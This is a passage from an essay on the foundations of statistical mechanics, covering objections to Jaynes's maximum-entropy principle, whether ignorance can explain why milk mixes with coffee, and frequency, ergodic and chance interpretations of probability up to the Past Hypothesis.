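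One can also repair the rule by treating the value of the constraint as uncertain. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) does this for a three-faced die, turning uncertainty about its mean into uncertainty about the probabilities of the faces. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) apply Bayes's theorem to observations in the usual way, and express knowledge of averages through a prior that favours high-entropy distributions and tolerates some deviation from the constraint. On their account, Jaynes's principle is a special case of Bayesian inference. In both repairs the reasoner assigns probabilities to many possible distributions, whereas Jaynes's principle selects a single one.

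### The Friedman–Shimony argument

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that a reasoner who follows Jaynes's rule claims to know more than she does. A three-sided die numbered 1 to 3 is enough to illustrate their argument.

Someone who knows nothing about the die gives each face probability 1/3. She expects to learn its mean and then to maximise the entropy. The three probabilities will be in the proportions e^b, 1 and e^−b, where b is the multiplier, so the probability of face two will be

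1/(1 + e^b + e^−b) = 1/(1 + 2 cosh b)

The function cosh b is the average of e^b and e^−b. It equals 1 when b is zero, which happens when the mean is 2, and is larger for every other b. The probability of face two therefore never exceeds 1/3. It is 0.268 if the mean is 2.5 and 0.084 if the mean is 2.9.

A consistent Bayesian's present probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities she might have after learning something, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If she thought means of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 equally likely, her present probability for face two would be 0.29. But she started at 1/3, and her probability after learning the mean would be 1/3 if the mean is 2 and lower otherwise. The average can equal 1/3 only if she was certain, before anyone threw the die, that its mean was 2.

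The original version concerned heat. Assigning equal probabilities to all the microstates of a body gives a canonical distribution with β = 0, which corresponds to infinite temperature, so someone who knew nothing about the body would have to be certain that it was infinitely hot.

In a 1979 passage that Foley and Scharfenaker quote, Jaynes wrote that a statement about the mean of a distribution cannot go into Bayes's theorem because it is not a statement about any event. If so, the averaging step cannot be applied to it. But, as he says in the same passage, the average of a series of throws is an event, and that average is what an experimenter has. He claimed that maximum entropy and Bayes's theorem agree for a large number of throws. They do if every sequence of throws is equally probable at the start, but that assumption is problematic.

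The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion as reasonable in 1972. He proved that if the background information does not link one throw to another, the long-run average must, with probability one, equal the expectation. A loaded die would behave differently, but someone who knows about the load has more information. A prediction with probability one can still be wrong if the data behind it are incomplete.

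Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, replied that anyone who knows an object is a die knows that its centre of mass lies somewhere inside it, and that a centre of mass nearer to one face favours the opposite face. To be certain of a long-run average of 3.5, that person would have to give probability zero to nearly every position the centre of mass could have, which does not express ignorance. Shimony added that having no information about links between throws does not show that there are none. He also extended the original proof to any set of three or more distinct energies, so that it covers an ordinary die too. Hobson was right that a probability of one relative to some data does not guarantee the result, but he did not show that ignorance justifies such a probability, and Shimony's argument seems stronger.

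### Conditioning on sequences of throws

In 1985 the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that the principle can be seen as a case of ordinary Bayesian conditioning. The reasoner starts with equally probable sequences and keeps only those with the reported average. If the sequences are long, the frequencies in one of them are almost certainly close to the maximum-entropy distribution. Seidenfeld objected that conditioning and the principle agree only for a reasoner who was practically certain of the average beforehand.

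Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, defends Skyrms by arguing that in an infinite set of possibilities, something with probability zero can still happen. A reasoner who gives probability one to an average of 3.5 therefore has not ruled out other averages and can revise her beliefs if she learns that the average is different. Yu adds that the difficulty is general, because any Bayesian who wants to take account of an average must enlarge her set of possibilities, and any enlargement commits her to some opinion about which average will turn up.

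Both points are true, but neither is enough to defend the epistemic reading. If all sequences are equally probable, the chance that 1,000 throws average 4.5 or more is about 1 in 10⁷⁹. If they do, the reasoner must attribute the result to chance, since she started out sure that the throws were independent and the die fair. Her probability of a six is now 0.347 for a throw picked at random from the thousand. For the next throw, which is what Jaynes asked about, it is still 1/6, because each sequence consistent with the result is equally likely to continue with any of the six faces.

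To get 0.347 for the next throw, she needs an opinion on how the throws are connected. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, gives a sufficient one. She has a prior over the die's long-run frequencies that is concentrated around equal frequencies, and a number L sets how strongly. If L is large and the number of throws N is much larger still, her probabilities for the next throw approach the maximum-entropy distribution. If instead L is much larger than N, she practically ignores the reported average. So the maximum-entropy distribution describes the state of knowledge of someone who began with a firm opinion that the die was nearly fair.

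Someone less sure that a die is fair may not assign the maximum-entropy probabilities. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, imagine a three-sided die from a novelty shop, which a friend throws many times and finds to average 2. Maximising the entropy gives each face probability 1/3. But an average of 2 requires only that faces one and three have the same chance x, so face two has the chance 1 − 2x, and x can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Someone who considers all these values of x equally likely gives face two probability 1/2. Neapolitan and Jiang prefer 1/2 for the novelty die, but would keep 1/3 for a die from a shop known for fair ones.

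The same even treatment works for other means, and it lets us check the Friedman–Shimony condition. The table gives the probability of face two.

| Reported mean | Maximum entropy | Even spread over the possible chances |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2.2 | 0.323 | 0.400 |
| 2.5 | 0.268 | 0.250 |
| 2.9 | 0.084 | 0.050 |
| Average over all means | 0.288 | 0.333 |

The last row weights each mean by its probability under the even spread. A reasoner who starts with the even spread gives face two 1/3 before she learns anything, as she should, while taking every mean from 1 to 3 seriously. If she planned to maximise the entropy after learning the mean, she would have to start at 0.288 instead. Yu is right that this reasoner also has an opinion about which mean will turn up, but her opinion is broad, whereas Jaynes's rule would require her to be certain of the mean in order to start at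 1/3.

### Two kinds of ignorance, and supposing

Caticha thinks Friedman and Shimony confuse two states of mind. One person knows nothing about the three-sided die and gives each face 1/3. Another knows that the mean number of spots is the quantity that matters for this die, but doesn't know its value. Averaging over the possible means, she gives face two less than 1/3. There is no paradox, because she knows something the first person does not. Caticha supports this by relabelling the faces, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. If the mean of the new labels were the relevant quantity, the same reasoning would make the die biased against face one. Someone who knows nothing about the die has no reason to favour one labelling over another, so he cannot use the mean at all.

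The reply works for a body in thermal equilibrium, where physicists have reasons to single out energy. It works less well for Jaynes's die, where the reasoner is told an average and has no evidence that the number of spots matters physically. Caticha still lets her maximise the entropy, but warns that the predictions may be poor. But then someone who starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each face, and expects to be told an average later, is in the position that Friedman and Shimony described.

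Skyrms offered another reply in 1987, arguing that maximising the entropy is a way of supposing something rather than of updating beliefs after learning it. Someone who is sure that a die is fair, and then learns that a thousand throws averaged 4.5, would start to suspect the die or the report. If she only supposes that the expectation is 4.5, she can imagine the die that differs least from a fair one and has that expectation, and the maximum-entropy distribution is a natural candidate for describing it. The probabilities she reaches under various suppositions need not average out to her present ones, because she does not expect to find out which supposition is true. The Friedman–Shimony argument therefore does not apply to the principle as a rule for supposing. This is probably the most successful of the replies, but it gives up a lot, because Jaynes wanted the distribution a physicist should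 adopt after learning something by measurement.

### Credences about chances

Van Enk imagines a machine that throws Jaynes's die in a precisely controlled way, so that each face has a definite physical chance, and he gives the reasoner credences about those chances. Someone who denies that chances exist can do the same mathematics, provided she thinks the order of the throws doesn't matter and the series could go on indefinitely.

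He solves the problem in two ways. The first maximises the entropy of the credences about the chances, subject to an expected number of spots of 4.5. The second starts with credences spread evenly over all possible sets of chances and updates them by Bayes's theorem on an average of 4.5 in an unlimited number of throws. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how uncertain the reasoner is about each chance.

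| Spots | Jaynes | Maximum entropy over chances | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.068 (0.069) | 0.062 (0.050) |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 (0.083) | 0.078 (0.062) |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.106 (0.103) | 0.103 (0.083) |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.145 (0.133) | 0.153 (0.125) |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.218 (0.176) | 0.262 (0.146) |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.380 (0.214) | 0.342 (0.196) |

The three answers are close compared with their uncertainty, and van Enk sees little point in arguing over whether 0.347 or 0.380 is the better figure for a six. The uncertainty matters to anyone who bets on more than one throw, because the probability of two sixes in a row is the squared probability of one six plus the squared standard deviation of that probability. With Bayesian updating this is about 0.155, whereas independent throws would give 0.117. Jaynes admitted that his solution could not be used to answer such questions.

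An average of 3.5 shows even more clearly what Jaynes's single distribution leaves out. His rule gives each face 1/6, just as it does for someone who has heard nothing about the die, even though the person who has heard the average can now rule out almost every set of chances she had considered possible. Bayesian updating gives 0.141 each for one and six, 0.166 each for two and five, and 0.193 each for three and four.

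In physics these disagreements mostly disappear. Van Enk's maximum-entropy solution corresponds to the canonical distribution, and his Bayesian solution to the distribution for an isolated system of known energy. The two solutions become equivalent for a die with very many sides, much as Gibbs's distributions do for a gas with very many particles. The canonical distribution's good predictions therefore give little help in choosing between these accounts of a reasoner's knowledge. Those predictions also depend on facts with no counterpart in the dice problem, such as that energy is conserved and that a small body can exchange it with a heat bath.

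## Whether ignorance can explain why milk mixes with coffee

Milk poured into coffee spreads evenly through the cup within a minute or two. The textbook explanation is that spreading is overwhelmingly probable, because nearly all the microstates compatible with freshly poured milk, measured by volume in phase space, evolve into microstates in which the milk has spread. On Jaynes's view, that probability describes what someone knows about the cup. His critics reply that the milk would mix even if nobody knew anything about it.

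### The objection

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Milk mixes with coffee whatever anyone knows about the cup.
2. Something explains an event only if it is relevant to the event's happening.
3. Our ignorance of the cup's microstate is not relevant to whether the milk mixes.
4. The probabilities of statistical mechanics help to explain the mixing.

If all four are true, those probabilities cannot describe our ignorance.

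David Albert gave the best-known version of this argument in *Time and Chance* (2000). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that exactly one probability distribution correctly expresses that nothing we know favours one microstate over another. Even then, he asks, can anyone seriously think that our ignorance "plays some part in bringing it about" that milk dissolves in coffee? He also argues that if probabilities have something to do with what happens, we cannot work them out from our ignorance of a cup's microstate, and if they don't, they cannot explain how anything behaves.

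Albert concludes that the usual rule, which makes the probability of a region of phase space proportional to its volume, is an empirical claim about actual systems. The rule fails if applied too widely. For example, it implies that the spatula in a randomly chosen apartment should be in the bathtub more often than in the kitchen drawer, because the bathtub is bigger. Albert therefore limits the rule to systems described by their macrostates, where it gives the right predictions.

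The dilemma overlooks credences based on experience. A weather forecaster's 90 per cent confidence in rain is a credence, but it has a good deal to do with the weather if she has learned from past weather. Huggett argues similarly in a review of *Time and Chance* that although we don't know the microstate and have no reason to favour any one, we are justified in treating the possible microstates alike because experience has taught us how often things happen.

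Karl Popper had earlier explained why so many physicists accepted the subjective reading. In a passage quoted in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009), he wrote that it is the only reasonable option for a determinist, because physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism. Popper kept physical probabilities and rejected determinism. Critics of Jaynes who accept classical mechanics cannot reject determinism, so they need some other account of what a physical probability is.

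Meacham, in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, states the objection without mentioning causes. On the epistemic reading, "mixing is very probable" is a truth about what a rational person with certain evidence ought to believe. It is a necessary truth that can be known without experiment. But the milk might not have mixed, and we learned that it did by looking. Meacham doubts that necessary truths of this kind can explain facts like this one.

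Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026) argue in *Grand-Canonical Typicality* that if the probabilities of statistical mechanics were subjective, the theory could not deal with the formation of stars before humans existed. Taken literally, this is wrong, because people can hold credences about a time before anyone existed. An astronomer today can have a degree of confidence that a certain gas cloud collapsed ten billion years ago, and she could use Jaynes's rule to work out what it should be. Her confidence does not help to explain why the cloud collapsed, but that is Albert's objection again. The example's advantage is that nobody could suppose an observer was involved. Igelspacher and colleagues base their own account on how the great majority of a system's quantum states behave, a fact about typicality that holds whether or not anyone knows it.

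### Causes and predictions

One reply is that Jaynes offered his probabilities as grounds for a prediction, not as a cause. Parker (2006) develops this reply in most detail, in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*. The actual microstate of a particular cup when the milk goes in, together with the laws of motion, is sufficient to make the milk mix. If a probability also contributed, the mixing would have more causes than it needed, and the microstates the cup is not in would somehow influence what happens to it. Parker concludes that chances and frequencies don't make the milk mix any more than credences do, so no interpretation of probability can supply what Albert asks for.

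This answers Albert's question if the question is about causes. But the objection requires only that an explanation be relevant, and a fact can be relevant without being a cause. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle win a prize. That proportion helps explain why most people who bought a ticket won, although it did not cause any ticket to win. The buyers' ignorance of which ten tickets lose does not help explain why most of them won.

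Parker also explains why milk mixes with coffee in nearly every cup, by saying that nearly all the microstates in which actual cups start lead to mixing. He adds that Albert, who ties probabilities to actual frequencies, can do no better, since the fact that nearly all cups mix does not explain itself. This criticism is unfair because Albert's frequencies are of initial microstates, not of mixed cups, and it takes the laws of motion to get from those microstates to the mixing. Parker and Albert therefore explain the regularity by much the same fact about the cups, rather than by our ignorance of them.

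### Counting microstates

A second reply is that "ignorance" is a loose name for a count of microstates. A physicist who doesn't know the microstate expects the milk to mix because an overwhelming majority of the microstates compatible with her measurements lead to mixing. Her knowledge determines which microstates she counts, but how many of them lead to mixing depends on mechanics and is plainly relevant to whether milk mixes.

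Albert points out that the microstates that lead to abnormal behaviour are rare and scattered in tiny clusters throughout the macrostate's region of phase space. Any reasonably smooth distribution over the region therefore gives nearly the same predictions as the uniform one.

But the count alone does not explain the mixing either. Meacham considers the suggestion that the epistemic reading can draw on empirical facts, such as the laws of motion and the cup's macrostate. He answers by including these facts in the question, which becomes why the milk mixed given those laws and that macrostate. The answer can then add only that mixing was highly probable, which on the epistemic reading is a necessary truth about belief. Replacing that probability with the count gives a necessary truth about volumes instead. The laws and the macrostate mathematically determine the proportion of microstates that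 lead to mixing, and that proportion would be the same even if every actual cup started in one of the exceptional microstates. The explanation also needs the contingent fact that actual cups hardly ever do.

The philosopher Barry Loewer made the point with an imaginary universe in which entropy decreases. Its laws are the same as ours, but its particles started in one of the exceptional microstates. Someone there who maximised entropy would assign the same probabilities as we do and be badly wrong. Parker doubts that every small system in such a universe would behave abnormally, since a gas released into a larger box might still spread. He also repeats Jaynes's position that the rule gives the best predictions the information allows, though these may be false. This consistently defends the rule as a way of forming expectations, but it leaves the rule's success in our universe dependent on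 how actual microstates are distributed, which is Albert's point.

### Explaining the event or the expectation

A third reply is that the probabilities do not explain the mixing. On this view, the objection confuses why the milk mixed with why we should have expected it to mix. The cup's microstate and the laws of motion explain the first, and the probabilities explain the second. Jaynes drew a similar distinction between physical prediction, which describes the world, and inference, which describes our knowledge of it. Meacham cites Frigg and Uffink, among others, for the view that statistical mechanics does not explain such phenomena at all.

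Meacham thinks this view has serious drawbacks. If the only real explanation of why a gas spreads is that its molecules started out with positions and velocities that made it spread, then the fact that nearly all microstates lead to spreading explains nothing. Nineteenth-century physicists could already have given the first explanation, and they knew that gases spread, so it is hard to see what statistical mechanics offered them except a better explanation, as the philosopher Michael Strevens has argued. The same problem arises outside physics. The standard account of photosynthesis assumes that certain chemical reactions occur in sunlight, but statistical mechanics makes those reactions only very probable. If high probabilities explain nothing, neither does that account. Meacham calls the result "a kind of explanatory nihilism", though he thinks it is too early for a definite verdict because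 philosophers have done little work on this kind of explanation.

Most of this difficulty goes away if we separate a physicist's degree of belief from the facts that justify it. Milk mixes with coffee because nearly all microstates lead to mixing and actual cups rarely start in the exceptional ones. These facts also make it reasonable for a physicist to be nearly certain that the next cup will mix. The objection therefore refutes the claim that ignorance explains the mixing, but the probability the physicist assigns can still be a degree of belief.

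### Ignorance of a million molecules

Myrvold's two coin-tossers both give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss. One is certain that the coin is fair, while the other is ignorant of its bias and spreads her credence evenly over every possible chance λ of heads. The second gives two heads in two tosses a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, because 1/3 is the average of λ² over all values from 0 to 1.

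The same difference determines whether we should expect milk to mix. Suppose we have no idea which half of the cup each milk molecule will be in after a few minutes, so we give each a probability of one half of being on the left. If we are sure that every molecule has an even chance, independently of the others, then for a million molecules we will be practically certain that between 49 and 51 per cent are on the left. If we instead think the molecules share the same unknown chance of being on the left, and consider every value of that chance equally likely, then every number from zero to a million is equally probable, and we will be only 2 per cent confident that the share is in that range. We are completely ignorant about each molecule in both cases, but only in the first should we expect an even mixture.

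Jaynes would assume independence, because he thought we should not assume connections we have no information about. But experience with liquids is a better reason to assume independence here than a lack of information.

*Probability in Deterministic Physics* argues more generally that we cannot identify a state of ignorance without a prior view of which alternatives are equally probable. A dinner guest who gives equal credence to every dish in the cookbook seems not to know what the hosts will serve. A guest who gives half their credence to sea bass on quinoa pilaf and half to everything else seems to know a good deal. Yet both guests divide their credence evenly over a list of alternatives. We consider the first guest ignorant only because we already hold a belief about dinners, that the dishes in a cookbook are about equally likely to be served.

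### Sugar in water

Jaynes's best example is diffusion, where information seems to explain something that physics cannot. Sugar dissolved in water spreads from high concentration to low. In a very weak solution, the sugar molecules almost never meet, and each one is pushed only by the surrounding water, equally often in every direction. The forces on a molecule therefore don't depend on where the rest of the sugar is, and the best estimate of its average future displacement is zero. Since the laws of motion work equally well backwards in time, the same reasoning seems to give an average past displacement of zero too, which would mean no flow, even though the sugar does flow.

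Jaynes solves this by estimating the molecule's past position with Bayes's theorem, using what we know about the concentration. Estimating its future position doesn't require this correction, because once we know where it is now, where it might have been before is irrelevant to where it will go.

For example, suppose three neighbouring cells contain 1,000, 950 and 900 sugar particles from left to right, and at each step every particle jumps one cell left or right with equal probability. About 500 particles arrive in the middle from the left and about 450 from the right. A particle in the middle therefore came from the left with probability 500/950, or 0.526, though no force pushed it to the right. Its average displacement was 0.053 of a cell to the right on the last step and will be zero on the next, so the average over the two steps is 0.026 of a cell per step. Multiplying this by the 950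 particles in the middle gives a flow of 25 particles per step to the right. Counting jumps gives the same answer, since 500 particles cross from left to middle in each step and 475 cross back.

Jaynes's general result has the same form:

J = −(σ²/2τ) × dn/dx

Here J is the flow, n is the concentration at position x, and σ² is the average squared distance that a molecule moves in a time τ. In the example, σ² and τ are both 1 and the concentration falls by 50 per cell, so J is 25. The factor σ²/2τ is the diffusion coefficient, and Einstein had found the same formula for it by a more roundabout argument. Jaynes concluded that prior information, not the dynamics, breaks the symmetry between left and right.

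The figure of 0.526 is an inference. Someone who had watched the particle jump would replace it with 0 or 1, and someone who didn't know the concentrations would say 0.5 and predict no flow. But about 25 particles would still cross in each step, whatever either of them thought, because there is more sugar on the left and about half the particles in each cell jump each way. Jaynes is right that information breaks the symmetry of the estimate, but the difference in concentration itself breaks the symmetry of the flow.

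The reliability of the prediction again depends on how many of the possible motions agree with it. With so few particles, more would arrive from the right than from the left about once in a hundred steps. For a solution with about 10¹⁶ molecules, Jaynes says that the flow is very close to the predicted value in the great majority of motions compatible with the information.

The assumption that jumps are equally likely in both directions also contains more physics than it seems to. Suppose someone keeps the three concentrations steady, so that we know they will be 1,000, 950 and 900 after the next step as well. We could then run Jaynes's argument in reverse. If each particle in an outer cell after that step is equally likely to have come from either side, about 500 of those on the left and 450 of those on the right came from the middle. A particle now in the middle would then be more likely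 to go left, and sugar would flow from the dilute side to the concentrated side. This result is wrong, even though the calculation uses the same information about the future as Jaynes's uses about the past. Real particles jump left and right equally often when we follow them forwards in time, but their jumps are not evenly divided when we trace them back. Jaynes attributed the difference between past and future to our information, but here the information is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from how sugar and water behave.

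Albert's final version of the rule has a related difficulty, because it treats all microstates compatible with the information "we happen to have" as equally likely. Huggett objects that if ignorance cannot explain why ice melts in hot coffee, neither can the facts we happen to know. He suspects a slip of wording, but using only the system's present macrostate instead doesn't work. Albert describes a device that could put a system into a microstate from which its entropy will start to fall an hour later. After 59 minutes the macrostate looks ordinary, and if all the microstates compatible with it are equally likely, a fall in the next minute seems almost impossible. We must know about the device to predict the fall, but the device's action explains the fall whether or not anyone knew about it. Huggett leaves open which facts about a system the rule should use in place of our information.

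## Probability as a physical fact: frequencies, time averages, chances and typicality

If ignorance cannot explain why milk mixes with coffee, the probability that it will mix should describe the milk and coffee themselves. Physicists and philosophers have suggested four things it could describe: how often similar systems mix, how much of its time a system spends mixed, a chance that follows from the laws of nature, and the proportion of microstates that lead to mixing. Each has to be compatible with classical mechanics, in which the cup's microstate determines what will happen. This makes it hard to treat the probability as the strength of the cup's tendency to mix, which is how Popper understood physical probabilities in general.

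### Frequencies

The applied mathematician Richard von Mises defined the probability of a result as the limit of its relative frequency. If a result R occurs n(R) times in n trials, its probability is the value that n(R)/n approaches as n grows. For any margin, however small, the frequency eventually stays within that margin of the limit.

The frequency definition explains why probabilities are testable. Vervoort (2026) points out in *A unified interpretation of probability* that scientists always check a probability by counting, even when a theory such as quantum mechanics supplies the number. In some bodies the frequency also matters physically. In a crystal at 300 kelvin with 10²⁰ barely interacting two-level particles, the share in the upper state will be 26.9 per cent, give or take a few billionths of a per cent, and this share determines how much energy the particles hold.

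The molecules of a liquid affect one another, so an independent trial has to be a whole cup of liquid, not a single molecule. Gibbs's ensemble is an imaginary collection of as many such cups as we like. Frigg objects that the laboratory contains only one real system, so we can make at most one draw from the ensemble and have no grounds for deciding how other draws would turn out. Repeated measurements of the same cup don't provide the independent trials von Mises required, because the cup's condition at one reading affects its condition at the next.

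The definition also leaves unclear which systems to count. Suppose a laboratory has a million two-level particles, half in a bath at 300 kelvin and half in a bath at 100 kelvin. About 27 per cent of the warm particles and 4.7 per cent of the cold ones are in the upper state, or 15.8 per cent of all the particles. A warm particle's probability could therefore be 0.27, if we count only the warm half, or 0.158, if we count the whole collection. The warm half seems the right choice, because temperature affects energy. But the particle also belongs to the group of particles in exactly its own microstate, and in that group the share is 0 or 1. Our description of the systems must include what matters without fixing the result, and the definition doesn't specify how detailed that description should be.

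Vervoort replies by making the conditions part of the definition of probability. He assigns probabilities only to events that can recur under similar conditions and whose frequency stabilizes as the trials accumulate. He divides each set-up into an object and its environment, or into an object, a part that starts each trial and a part that detects the outcome. Changing any of these parts makes a different set-up, in which the event may have a different probability. He also replaces the infinite limit with a stated precision, since nobody performs infinitely many trials.

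This answers the question about the warm particle, because the bath is part of its set-up. It does less for the cup of coffee, where choosing the conditions means choosing a macrostate, and somebody has to know which conditions matter. If a frequency fails to settle, Vervoort would look for a change in the conditions, as a physicist would if readings of a magnetic field jumped from 0.5 to 0.7 tesla and stayed there. Jaynes treated failed predictions similarly, by looking for a missing constraint. In both cases a single failure can't refute the general principle, though Vervoort can cite many experiments in which frequencies did settle. He regards the question of why they settle as one of the most intriguing problems in science and philosophy. For a cup of coffee, statistical mechanics should answer that question.

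### Time averages

The second proposal defines the probability of a macrostate as the fraction of time that a single system spends in it over an unlimited period.

This fraction can depend on how the system started. For example, a clock hand might jump between 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. If it jumps five places at a time, it visits all 12 positions before repeating, so it spends half its time in positions 0 to 5 wherever it starts. If it jumps four places at a time, it visits only three positions before repeating. A hand that starts at 0 visits 0, 4 and 8 and spends two thirds of its time in positions 0 to 5, while a hand that starts at 2 visits 2, 6 and 10 and spends one third of its time in positions 0 to 5.

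In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved a general theorem about such averages. It applies to any system whose motion preserves volume, as a gas's does by Liouville's theorem, and whose available microstates fill a finite volume. For a quantity f, the time average starting from microstate x is

f\*(x) = the limit, as τ → ∞, of (1/τ) ∫ f(xₜ) dt, taken from t = 0 to τ

where xₜ is the microstate that x turns into after a time t. Birkhoff showed that this limit exists for every starting microstate, except perhaps for a set of volume zero. A system is ergodic if its available region cannot be divided into two parts, each with a volume above zero, such that no trajectory ever passes from one to the other. The clock with five-place jumps meets this condition and the clock with four-place jumps does not. In an ergodic system the time average of f equals its average over the whole region,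 again except for a set of starting microstates with volume zero. The fraction of time spent in a macrostate is then that macrostate's share of the volume.

If a system were ergodic, it would spend nearly all its time in equilibrium, because the equilibrium macrostate fills nearly all the volume. Ergodicity would also explain why physicists should use the uniform distribution for an isolated system, because that would then be the only distribution that both stays the same over time and gives probability zero to every set of volume zero.

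The first objection is that the theorem concerns infinite time. Textbooks argue that a measurement lasts so long, compared with the time between molecular collisions, that the instrument in effect records an infinite time average. Frigg replies that a finite time average can differ greatly from an infinite one, however long the measurement lasts. And if instruments did record infinite time averages, their readings would never change, so we could never observe a change such as milk spreading.

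Visiting every microstate would also take far too long. Suppose a box holds 100 molecules, and we record only which half of the box each one is in. There are 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible arrangements. If the arrangement changed every trillionth of a second, visiting each one once would take at least 1.3 × 10¹⁸ seconds, about three times the age of the universe. Yet 100 molecules released from one corner spread through the box in a fraction of a second, so a gas evidently doesn't reach equilibrium by visiting all its microstates.

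Aleksandr Khinchin offered a better explanation in the 1940s. Quantities such as the total kinetic energy are sums of one contribution from each molecule, and in a large system such a sum has nearly the same value in nearly all the available microstates. Khinchin proved that the time average of these quantities is close to their overall average for nearly all microstates. Up to constant factors, the microstates for which the two differ by a relative amount of more than n^(−1/4) take up at most a share n^(−1/4) of the volume, where n is the number of particles. For 10²³ particles, n^(−1/4) is about two millionths. But his proof assumes that the total energy is also a sum of separate contributions, in which case the molecules never collide and the gas cannot reach equilibrium. Khinchin called this the "methodological paradox". Later mathematicians obtained similar results for interacting molecules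 in the limit of an infinitely large system. All these results depend mainly on the size of the system and the volume of the normal microstates, and rather little on time.

The second objection concerns the exceptions of volume zero. A ball on a frictionless table with two parallel straight sides joined by half-circles is an ergodic system, but a ball moving exactly at right angles to the straight sides will bounce between the same two points forever. The starting conditions that do this have volume zero, because the angle must be exact, but they are possible. A set of volume zero can also be large in other ways, as the fractions are: they have length zero on the number line, but there are infinitely many of them in every interval. Whether a real system starts in one of the exceptional microstates is a question of fact, as Frigg notes, and a theorem about volumes cannot settle it.

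David Malament and Sandy Zabell tried to justify ignoring the exceptions. They assumed that shifting a set of microstates very slightly should only slightly change the probability of finding the system in it, and proved that this is equivalent to giving probability zero to every set of volume zero. The assumption is plausible for the ball, since nobody can aim it at exactly a right angle. Defended this way, though, it is a claim about how people and natural processes prepare systems, and Malament and Zabell said little to support it.

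Many systems are not ergodic. The atoms of a solid vibrate around fixed positions, so the solid never reaches most microstates with the same energy. The molecules of an ideal gas never collide, so each keeps the same energy forever. Physicists treat both successfully with the standard distributions, so ergodicity cannot be the general reason those distributions work. Proving ergodicity took decades, even for idealised hard balls. When Frigg wrote in 2008, mathematicians had proved it for at most four balls in a box. In 2013 Nándor Simányi published a proof for any number of balls in a space where a ball leaving on one side re-enters on the other.

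The physicist David Lavis repaired the time-average account by dropping the requirement that the whole region be ergodic. A region that is not ergodic still divides into ergodic pieces, just as the clock with four-place jumps divides into four cycles of three positions. Lavis defines a system's probabilities by the time it spends in each macrostate while moving within its own piece. A hand that starts at 0 therefore has a probability of two thirds of being in positions 0 to 5, even though these are half of all the positions. He also replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is in equilibrium with a property that comes in degrees, which he calls commonness. A microstate is more common if its macrostate takes up more volume. A system behaves as thermodynamics requires if it spends most of its time in very common microstates and rarely makes large excursions from them.

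In *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?*, Werndl and Frigg likewise define equilibrium by the long-run fraction of time a system spends in a state. They prove a theorem about when an equilibrium state exists and apply it to a range of gases, including the ideal gas.

These changes work well for solids and ideal gases, and they make probability a fact about a single system, independent of any observer. They don't explain why real systems hardly ever start in a piece with abnormal behaviour. The small total volume of such pieces doesn't explain it either, because many other unchanging distributions weight the pieces differently. Lavis's probabilities also describe the very long run, but we want to know whether the milk will mix in the next minute.

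### Chances and the beginning of the universe

Albert and Loewer take the probabilities to be chances, which come from the laws of nature. Their account starts from the problem that the uniform distribution over a macrostate gives excellent predictions but terrible retrodictions (inferences about the past).

Meacham illustrates the problem with a half-melted ice cube in a cup of hot water. Nearly all the microstates compatible with this description lead to lukewarm water without ice five minutes later. Each of these microstates has a counterpart in the same macrostate, with every molecule in the same position but moving at the opposite velocity, and the uniform distribution gives both the same weight. Because the laws work equally well backwards, each microstate's past is its counterpart's future in reverse. Nearly all the microstates therefore also came from lukewarm water. The distribution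 implies that five minutes ago the cup almost certainly held only lukewarm water, and that the half-melted ice cube has formed by itself since then.

A toy model by the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest gives the same result in numbers. A hundred numbered balls lie in two urns. At each step, someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. If the first urn now holds 70 balls, it will hold 69 after the next step with probability 0.70. If every arrangement of the balls is equally probable, it also held 69 one step ago with probability 0.70, so the balls were probably more evenly spread in the past. But if we know that the first urn held all 100 balls 46 steps ago, then it held 71 one step ago with probability about 0.70. Knowing the initial state corrects our inference about the past and leaves the prediction for the next step unchanged.

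We cannot correct the retrodiction by consulting our memories or photographs of the ice cube. These are physical systems too, and under the uniform distribution they are far more likely to have formed by chance than to record a past with lower entropy. Assuming that the entropy was low when the experiment began does not help either, because the same reasoning then implies that it was higher just before that. This problem recurs for any earlier starting point we choose, unless it is a moment with no past.

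Albert and Loewer therefore apply the low-entropy assumption to the beginning of the universe. Their account has three parts, and Dorst, in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, states the second and third in this way:

1. the dynamical laws, which govern how microstates change;
2. the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy;
3. the Statistical Postulate, a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that macrostate.

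The probability of a statement about the world today is then the proportion, by volume, of microstates in which it is true, among those that are compatible with the present macrostate and developed from the initial one. This excludes microstates in which the ice cube formed by itself, because they did not develop from the initial macrostate. For the predictions to stay correct, microstates with abnormal futures must be as rare among those that remain as in the whole macrostate. Albert thinks they are, because they are scattered so thinly, but Frigg notes that he gives no proof.

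Meacham explains why the Past Hypothesis has to be a law and not an ordinary hypothesis about the past. A uniform distribution over all possible initial microstates would make a low-entropy beginning extremely improbable, so anyone who used it to set their credences would have to reject the Past Hypothesis. The law must therefore give the low-entropy beginning probability one.

Loewer uses David Lewis's account of laws, in which laws summarise events and do not force them to happen. Lewis compared sets of statements that combine truths about the world's history with statements of probability. A set that says more is usually less simple, and the laws belong to the set with the best balance of simplicity, informativeness and fit, where fit means the probability that the set gives to the actual history. The chances are whatever probabilities appear in that set. Philosophers call this view Humean,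 after David Hume, who denied that we ever observe one event compelling another.

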